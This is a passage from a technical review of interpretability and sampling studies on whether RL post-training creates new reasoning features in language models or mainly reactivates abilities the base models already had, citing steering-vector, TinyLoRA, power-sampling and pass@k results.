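Du and colleagues obtained similar evidence without directly editing any activations. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a model's accuracy before RL from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after RL. The resulting changes in feature strengths also correlated with those from RL (0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On the harder MATH-500, however, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from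 RL, which raised it to 61.4%.

Longer training also improved more than the model's formatting. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the any-format score was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model, and the model used the wrapper 98.3% of the time. In the short training run, about 86% of the total strengthening occurred by step 50, and reasoning-related features changed later. Studies of short runs will therefore tend to find that RL teaches formatting.

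### An arithmetic feature set that cannot be injected

Du and colleagues also searched for features involved in the reasoning. They selected features that were strong in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics problems from trivial ones, became stronger with RL on several benchmarks, and dominated the later part of a solution.

Removing this set from the RL model lowered its any-format score from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, but hardly changed its performance on general knowledge and logic questions. In one example, the model still wrote structured reasoning but got the numbers wrong. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. The RL model therefore relies on the features in the first set, although at such a late layer they may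 help it write the right digits as much as calculate them.

Adding the same features to the starting model raised accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The best attempt held the features at a fixed strength. The features existed before RL, since Du and colleagues had chosen them partly because they were active when the starting model happened to answer correctly. After RL, they stayed active throughout a solution instead of fading as they did in the starting model.

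Injecting a feature at a fixed strength also works poorly when the feature has to change during a calculation. If a feature tracks whether a running total needs a carry, holding it constant will be wrong at about half the steps. The failed injection is therefore compatible with reweighting over time, new connections that keep the features active, or a new feature elsewhere that sustains them. Du and colleagues call the set a dynamically sustained computation, which is a fair description but doesn't identify what sustains it.

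### Thirteen features that seem to emerge

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the clearest claim that RL creates features. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and applied a single temporal SAE, a type that encourages some features to stay steady across neighbouring tokens, to 29 checkpoints. They found 13 features whose "ReasonScore" began near zero and rose throughout training. One was active on the phrase that introduces a boxed final answer, another on openings such as "Identify the roots", and a third on "we can write" before an equation. The researchers conclude that RL built these behaviours from scratch rather than just strengthening existing ones.

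A score near zero does not mean that a feature was inactive. For each feature, the score is

p_reasoning · H^α − p_other

where p_reasoning is the feature's share of all feature activation on a list of reasoning words, p_other is its share on all other words, H measures how evenly it responds to different groups of reasoning words, and α sets how much that evenness counts. Suppose a feature responds evenly, so that H is 1, and accounts for 0.1% of the activation on both kinds of word. It scores exactly zero however active it is. If training raises its share on reasoning words to 0.3%, its score rises to 0.002, and the feature seems to have appeared from nothing.

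The measurements also omit the model before RL, since the first checkpoint comes after two training steps. The researchers trained the SAE only on the final checkpoint, so if a feature's direction shifted slightly during the run, the SAE would make that feature look weaker at the start. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already solved about 65% of MATH-500 before RL. It must often have written equations and stated final answers to do that, so it probably already had some way of representing those steps.

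Another result in the same paper makes it hard to equate emerging features with new abilities. The researchers grouped problems by whether the base model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts, trained a separate model on each group, and counted the features that emerged in only one of these models.

| Training problems | Features that emerged only there | Average score on five benchmarks |
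|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 30.9% |
| Easy (all 8 attempts correct) | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium (some correct) | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard (none correct) | 35 | 31.9% |

Training on problems of medium difficulty improved the model most but produced the fewest of these features, while training on hard problems produced by far the most and barely improved the model. A few of the features from hard problems promoted words used in proofs, such as "implies" and "assume", but the researchers consider many of the others statistical artifacts.

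*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* did not test removing the 13 features from the trained model or adding them to the base model. It therefore provides evidence that RL made certain features more selective for reasoning text, which may be an important change, but this evidence meets none of the four conditions for calling a feature new.

### A single feature for calling tools

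In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to call external tools by writing structured requests that name the tool and its inputs. When they multiplied the contribution of one RL-only feature by 32, the share of prompts on which the RL model named a suitable tool rose by 65 percentage points.

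Shportko and colleagues used a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which fixed the feature's base-model vector at zero in advance. The feature is therefore RL-only by design, and the label is not evidence that the base model lacks the direction. The researchers also steered only the RL model with the feature, so they did not test whether the base model would respond.

Other features could produce similar gains. Steering 38 shared features raised the score by 62.5 points, and steering two features from an ordinary crosscoder raised it by 57.5. The exclusive feature was more convenient because steering it alone was enough. Each of these figures is the best result from many settings tried on 40 prompts, and the researchers did not retest them on new prompts.

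The score also seems easy to disturb. The RL model named a suitable tool on only 19% of prompts, and replacing its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised this to 50.1% on average. In one example, the prompt listed some tools but contained no clear request. The unsteered model sensibly asked for clarification. The steered model invented a user question and called a tool to answer it, which counted as a success. The feature seems to increase the model's tendency to call a tool more than its ability to choose one well.

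According to its label, the feature is active mainly on the markers that surround tool calls and responses. A base model is unlikely to represent one developer's template, so RL may have created a detector for it. But when the researchers passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the model named a suitable tool on 6.8% of prompts, up from zero, though it never produced the required format. This suggests that shared features contain some of the information for choosing a tool, although the crosscoders could also have added information learned from the RL model. Shportko and colleagues do not claim that RL gave the model an ability it completely lacked, and they did not test how well a carefully prompted base model would use tools.

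### Emergent attention heads

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. RL does not add heads, so a head in the trained model can be new only in the sense that its function has changed.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) searched for emergent attention heads. They gave a model a pair of prompts, one continuing in the model's usual style and the other in a contrasting style. They scored each connection between components by multiplying the difference in activation between the prompts by an estimate of how strongly the output depended on that connection. The highest-scoring connections formed the model's circuit. They called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

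Under this definition, a head can count as emergent without changing its function, for example if it ranked just below the cut-off before training and just above it afterwards. Some heads may also have entered the circuit because the text changed. For the base model, the main prompt used an ordinary answer and the contrasting prompt used long reasoning, while for the reasoning model the two were reversed.

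In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT produced many emergent attention heads, about half of them within 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO produced far fewer. They entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated, and one run had only one emergent head after 2,500 steps. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly optimises existing knowledge and pathways rather than building new ones from scratch. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, however, GRPO produced many more emergent heads, which they tentatively attribute to the model's weaker mathematical ability at the start.

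The researchers also took the attention heads that emerged in one GRPO run and changed the strength of those same heads in the base model. Halving the heads' output lowered the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised its score on another mathematics benchmark from 56% to 63%. The AIME score fell from four correct answers to one, which could be chance. Still, both results suggest that these heads already affected the model's answers before RL.

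### When RL reactivates an existing mode

Hybrid reasoning models offer a better test of whether inactive attention heads are absent from a model, because researchers can switch the same weights into another mode. Qwen3 can write a long chain of reasoning before answering, or skip it when the prompt contains an empty thinking block, which marks the thinking as finished. Park and colleagues found no attention heads exclusive to the thinking mode in Qwen3-8B, even though the model scored 80% on the 2024 AIME with thinking and 30% without.

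In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *The Path Not Taken*, trained three Qwen3 models by GRPO with thinking turned off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model already scored 74% with thinking turned on, so these changes would look like the emergence of reasoning only if the non-thinking mode were considered in isolation.

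The researchers measured the internal change by having the models read identical text. They averaged the original model's activations separately with thinking turned on and with it turned off, and called the difference between the two averages the thinking direction. They then compared the trained and original models with thinking turned off. RL had moved the activations along the thinking direction by 56% of the distance between the original model's two modes. The total change had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with that direction, so the direction accounts for about half of the change's squared length. The rest of the change lies in other directions, and this measure does not identify what it represents.

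Zhu, Liu and colleagues multiplied the weight change from RL by factors greater than one, without further training. Accuracy rose to as much as 72%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode. When the weight change was tripled, 51% of answers contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although thinking was off and no block was open. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 answers with thinking off. The marker typically appeared 91% of the way through an answer, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode. The reward did not depend on the marker, so the most natural explanation is that RL was moving the model towards a mode it already had.

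Intervening on the activations linked this shift to the improvement. Using only the original model, the researchers found eight directions per layer that separated the two modes. When they reset the trained 8-billion-parameter model's activations along these directions to their original values, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Transferring the trained values to the original model reproduced a considerable part of the gain. They also found that a small set of attention heads keeps the model out of thinking mode by attending to the empty block, and that RL's effect passes through the same heads.

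GRPO itself may explain why this happens. Among answers to the same question, the ones GRPO reinforced were more like the thinking mode than the ones it suppressed, and a gradient step based on this difference moved the model towards that mode. The model could get more reward without learning a new way of reasoning, because it already had the thinking mode and some of its answers resembled it.

This is the strongest evidence among these studies that RL can produce a large gain by reactivating existing features. The researchers identified the relevant directions in the original model before testing their effect in the trained one, a standard that the claims of new features do not meet. However, Qwen3's thinking mode came from earlier post-training. The results show that most of what the later RL run used already existed, but they cannot show whether pretraining or earlier post-training created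 it.

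## Reproducing the gains without retraining the base model

Some researchers freeze a model's weights and try to match RL's improvement with a much smaller change, such as adding a few fixed vectors or using a different sampling method. If they succeed, the frozen model must already have most of the abilities that the improvement requires. In many experiments, these interventions recover more than 85% of RL's gain. However, most of them use information from an RL run or an RL-trained model, and the share recovered can depend heavily on how the researchers measured the starting model's performance.

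That share is

(score with the intervention − score before RL) / (score after RL − score before RL)

For example, if RL raises accuracy from 40% to 60% and an intervention raises it to 58%, the intervention recovers 90% of the gain.

### One fixed vector per layer

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze four models, added one vector to the output of each layer, and used RL to train only the vectors. Every token of every problem received the same vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they contain about 43,000 numbers in total, compared with 1.5 billion weights. This table shows accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same collection:

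| Model | Problems | Before RL | Vectors only | Full RL | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
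| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

The lowest starting scores are misleading. Sinii and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 0.6% of the GSM8K problems, but they counted an answer only if it appeared in a box. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) measured 51.9% for the same model, using a language model as the grader and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Much of the 78-point gain therefore probably came from learning the format. The results for Qwen2.5-Math and the instruction-tuned Llama are more informative because those models started much higher.

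Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used the same method on six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K. The average scores were:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL, ordinary sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Before RL, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full RL | 43.8% | 26.4% |

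With ordinary sampling as the baseline, the vectors recovered 97% of the gain for Qwen and 96% for Llama. But greedy decoding alone recovered 36% and 67%, so a good part of the gain could have come from making the models' choices less random.

A single vector in one of Qwen's middle layers reached 40.0% accuracy, and one in the last layer reached 29.4%. The last-layer vector's effect was much easier to explain because no later layer processes it, so it can only make certain tokens more or less likely. It mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt instead raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector.

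Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, fitted vectors to make starting models imitate their RL-trained versions. They tested five starting models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One vector per layer recovered more than 85% of the gain from RL on most tasks. The vectors did much worse at imitating models trained without RL, so the method cannot reproduce every kind of training. Vectors near the output also did poorly unless their strength could vary from token to token. Two of the starting models had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning through SFT, so the vectors in those models may have activated something learned in earlier post-training.

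### Does a vector only amplify existing features?

Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies skills the pretrained network already has. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones.

The assumption is partly right. A fixed vector carries no information about the problem, and it only has an effect if later frozen layers respond to its direction. In the two-dimensional model described earlier, moving a base-model activation to (0, 2) had no effect because no later layer used the vertical axis. If adding a vector at an early or middle layer improves the answers, the later layers must already have been able to turn that shift into better answers.

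But a fixed vector can also change what a frozen network computes. Suppose a neuron calculates ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b each equal 1 if their feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron is active only when both features are present. A vector that raises the neuron's input by 1 changes this to ReLU(a + b), so the neuron is active when either feature is present, even though its weights are the same.

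The successful vectors also pointed in directions that the frozen models used little. Cai and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of a vector's squared length lay in the 10% of directions along which the activations varied most, compared with about 10% for a random vector. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL's weight changes mostly avoid the principal directions, and it casts doubt on describing the vectors as "amplifying existing features".

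A vector that matches RL's gain may work differently from RL, because very different vectors can have similar effects. Cai and colleagues' first set of vectors reached 67.5% on a science benchmark. They then trained seven more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the last reached 62.0%. But in a similar test on two layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found that the alternative vectors did not match the originals.

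### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, obtained large gains by training far fewer numbers. They started from LoRA, a common method that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to it. Their version, TinyLoRA, adds

UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V contain the two strongest components of W, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Every weight matrix in the model can share these numbers, so the whole model can have 13 trainable parameters, or even one.

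With 13 parameters and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. SFT did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trained parameters | Average score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
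| 0 | 40.3% | – |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7.6 billion (full RL) | 55.2% | 100% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as the sentence "Let's think step by step." That is far too little to hold a method for solving mathematics problems, but it could be enough to trigger one the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

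This is strong evidence that these gains required very little new information. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, which may well have taught it to solve such problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned, training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gain, and training 392 recovered 70%. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

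The GSM8K result also depends on the baseline. In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, instead of 76%, and training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points.

TinyLoRA works only through the strongest components of each weight matrix, which ordinary RL leaves mostly unchanged. This is another sign that a model can reach similar accuracy through quite different internal changes.

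### Switching vectors on at the right moments

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already carry out. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models:

1. They used a small SAE to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, they trained a vector to make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's at places where the two disagreed.
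3. On a new problem, the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model read along. Wherever their preferred next tokens differed, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model. A small trained network set its strength.

Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied RL directly to base models. The vectors recovered an average of 76% of their gains, while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens:

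| Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |

Despite the average result, the vectors fell well short for the two bigger models, failing to account for 40% to 51% of those models' gains on the harder MATH problems.

Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than leaving it unsteered. Choosing categories at random cut the share of the gains recovered from about 77% to 20–28% in the two models tested. The directions of the vectors and the choice of category therefore both matter.

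For the four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 through SFT, the average share recovered was only about 8%. The paper's headline figure of 11% seems to include a fifth model, QwQ-32B, which was trained with both SFT and RL. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches models when to use existing mechanisms, while SFT also teaches them new ones. They acknowledge that the low share for the SFT models could instead come from the limits of their vectors.

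The RL result is good evidence that base models can carry out many of the individual steps. But the RL-trained model still determined when to intervene and which category to use, and that could itself require a new feature, such as one that detects when a solution has gone wrong.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced one of these decisions to a direction in the base model. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. Their reasoning model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it learned from R1's answers through SFT, not RL.

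They had the base model read the reasoning model's answers and averaged its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations was similar (cosine similarity 0.74) and also had no such effect on the base model.

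This looks like recombination, because the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking and later training connected it to a new behaviour. It is unclear what the direction represents, since it was also active in many other contexts. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors also recovered almost none of the gain for this pair of models, so the result may not carry over to models trained only with RL.

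### Sampling differently from the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved base models' answers without training or outside information. They sampled from a power distribution, which raises the model's probability for each whole answer to the power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

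Power sampling is a special case of the exponential tilting described earlier. If the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability and β is 1/3, the tilting formula gives exactly the power distribution with α = 4. Power sampling therefore tests how much a model can improve by favouring the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability.

Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, whereas low-temperature sampling sharpens the choice of each next token separately. Suppose the first word A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and the first word B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it chooses B 69% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 3 × 0.2², so it chooses A 57% of the time, because A leads to the single most probable answer.

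No one can calculate the power distribution directly, since that would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly choosing a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after that point, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. This took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

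| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but low temperature alone recovered 67%. The GRPO model had trained only on mathematics, so its lower score on programming is not very surprising. Later methods made power sampling much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports 76.1% on MATH500 with the same model at about 1.5 times the normal running time. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8%, running up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler.

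### Borrowing 4% of the RL model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several of these explanations on harder problems. (A different Zhang team did the Fisher information study.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 10.0% to 19.3%.

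Power sampling did not help here. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 16.7% for greedy decoding, and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3%. A variant that resampled only at selected positions scored 9.8% on all 120 problems.

The difference from Karan and Du's results comes partly from the baseline. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled the base model at a fairly low temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already had some of the benefit of sharpening. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy only from 71.1% to 73.5%, or 18% of RL's gain. The AIME answers were also longer, and power sampling raised the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text tends to be highly probable, so a method that favours probable text can easily get stuck in it. The failure shows that the most probable answers are not reliably the best, but the base model could still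 have had the skills to solve the problems.

The most effective intervention combined the two models. At each position, the researchers compared the models' most likely next tokens. They used the RL model's token when the two differed and sampled from the base model otherwise. Only about 4% of tokens came from the RL model, but this raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% interval 77% to 109%).

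*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found that RLVR left next-token predictions nearly unchanged at most positions, often more than 80% and in some cases more than 98%. SFT changed predictions at many more positions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then tried to find out which of the borrowed tokens mattered:

| Change to the base model's answers | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
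| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the RL model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% | below zero |

All of the combined model's answers began with "Alright", because the RL model nearly always started that way. Forcing the base model to start with this word recovered about a third of the gain. The exact effect of the opening is uncertain, because "Alright, I" recovered only 17% and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

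In the third row, the base model generated every token after "Alright". The RL model only identified where the base model should use its most likely token instead of sampling. This recovered about half of the gain, so knowing where the two models disagreed helped even without the RL model's tokens.

The RL model's actual choices added another 3.7 points, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by rule made the base model worse. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, only 2.6% of the replacements involved openings, pause words or the prefix "Re", and about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

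The combined model's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% chosen by the RL model came to about 250 tokens per answer. In the successful answers to those hard problems, the RL model also changed an average of about five numbers. The high share recovered shows that the base model can continue well after the RL model's choices, but not that it could have made those choices itself.

The combined model also did better with 256 attempts per problem, solving 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its advantage was statistically significant over the RL model but not over the base model. Taking 92% of whole answers from the RL model and the rest from the base model solved only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within an answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that RL created new ways of reasoning, since neither model produced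 these answers alone.

### The same test on image generators

Image generators are a useful check because their gains from RL seem to depend closely on the prompt. For example, RL can make a model better at rendering whatever text the user asks for. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) imitated RL-tuned models with vectors that were the same for every prompt but could differ between stages of generation. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. In one image model, using RL to train only the vectors produced slightly larger gains than ordinary RL on both rewards tested.

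A fixed vector can have different effects on different prompts because the frozen network combines it with the prompt. In attention, each part of the image has a query vector, and each word of the prompt has a key vector. The better the two match, the more that part of the image draws on that word. If the steering vector shifts every word's key by the same amount δ, it multiplies the odds of attending to the text instead of the image by

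exp(q · δ / √d)

where q is the query and d is its length in numbers. Suppose two parts of an image each give 50% of their attention to the text, and the exponent is +1 for one and −1 for the other. The same shift raises the first to 73% and lowers the second to 27%.

The vectors and ordinary RL also seem to work in a similar way. When Meral and colleagues generated images using the text representations from the unmodified model, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in drawing text, and the RL-tuned model kept only 26.4%. These similar drops are better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching scores alone.

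However, another of their experiments weakens the argument that if vectors recover a large share of a gain, the model already had the knowledge behind it. They fitted vectors to models that had learned the faces of six fictional people through SFT. The original model could not have known these faces, but fixed vectors still recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness. It could already draw faces, so the vectors probably only needed to specify which combination of familiar features to draw. A trained LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more than the vectors did, which was not generally true after RL.

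### What small interventions leave open

These cases show that a small intervention can supply new information while the frozen model does most of the computation. The amount of information an intervention can supply matters more than the number of tokens or layers it affects. Power sampling supplies nothing from outside the model, "Alright" supplies one word, and TinyLoRA supplies as little as 26 bytes, so none of them can contain solutions to the test problems. A set of steering vectors contains tens of thousands of numbers and can therefore hold more of what was learned during training, but the same set is used for every problem.

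In methods that borrow tokens or switch vectors on at chosen moments, an RL-trained model reads each solution as it develops and can respond to its particular mistakes. These methods are therefore good tests of whether the base model can carry out the steps, but much weaker tests of whether it can choose which step to take.

A tiny intervention can trigger a long computation that the base model would almost never complete by itself. In the two-dimensional model, for example, strengthening one attention connection combined existing features into a new procedure. The experiments with fixed vectors and very few parameters are therefore fairly strong evidence that these gains did not require new features, but much weaker evidence that they did not come from recombining existing ones.

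## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the starting model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers have tested this by sampling hundreds or thousands of answers from models before and after RL. The starting models could usually solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions solved, and RL often removed more problems from the set a model could solve than it added. In a few cases, mostly outside mathematics, RL did enable a model to solve problems that the starting model could not.

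### How pass@k works and why the curves cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Using c/n in place of p would give 41%, and such estimates are too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

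Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after RL it solves one 60% of the time and the other never.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The RL model is far better on a single attempt, but the starting model overtakes it at 69 attempts. A crossing like this means that RL has made at least one problem harder for the model. RL could still have taught the model something, because the model could have learned to solve one problem while losing the ability to solve two others.

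### The comparison that started the debate

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the first broad comparison of this kind. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with RL versions that other teams had released. They drew 128 or 1,024 answers to each problem from six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested models for coding and visual mathematics, but the starting models for those tests had already been post-trained.

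The RL models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The starting models solved nearly all the problems that the RL models solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

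Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-answer accuracy improved mostly in the first 150 steps, and coverage fell mostly after that. On MATH500, however, all six RL algorithms tested raised pass@256 slightly, from the starting model's 96.2% to between 96.4% and 97.4%.

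A model trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts k. Yue and colleagues conclude that SFT on a stronger model's answers can add new reasoning, whereas current RL methods only make a model more likely to use reasoning paths its base model already had.

Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's more typical answers. This is weak evidence that the base model would write them. Suppose a model gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 90%, which is a perplexity of 1.11. If ten of the tokens have a probability of 1% instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, but the whole answer becomes about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less likely.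 A few such tokens can matter a lot. In the experiment described earlier, taking about 4% of tokens from an RL model recovered most of its gain.

### Which crossings hold up

A crossing can arise by chance from the particular problems in a benchmark. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) developed a stricter test, which accepts a crossing only if the RL model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger number. Of nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues relied on, only one passed at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of tests. Failing the test doesn't prove that a crossing is false, because detecting a small loss requires many problems.

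The limit on answer length also matters because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 12.2% from DeepScaleR, an RL model trained from it, and the curves did not cross. With a 32,000-token limit on the same 1,000 problems, the shares were 5.6% and 0.4%, and the curves had a crossing that passed the test.

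Chen Yang then used this longer limit on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. DeepScaleR and a ProRL model of the same size fell behind their shared starting model between 11 and 63 attempts. Two RL models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss up to 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, Chen Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and drew up to 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 problems. All four models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout.

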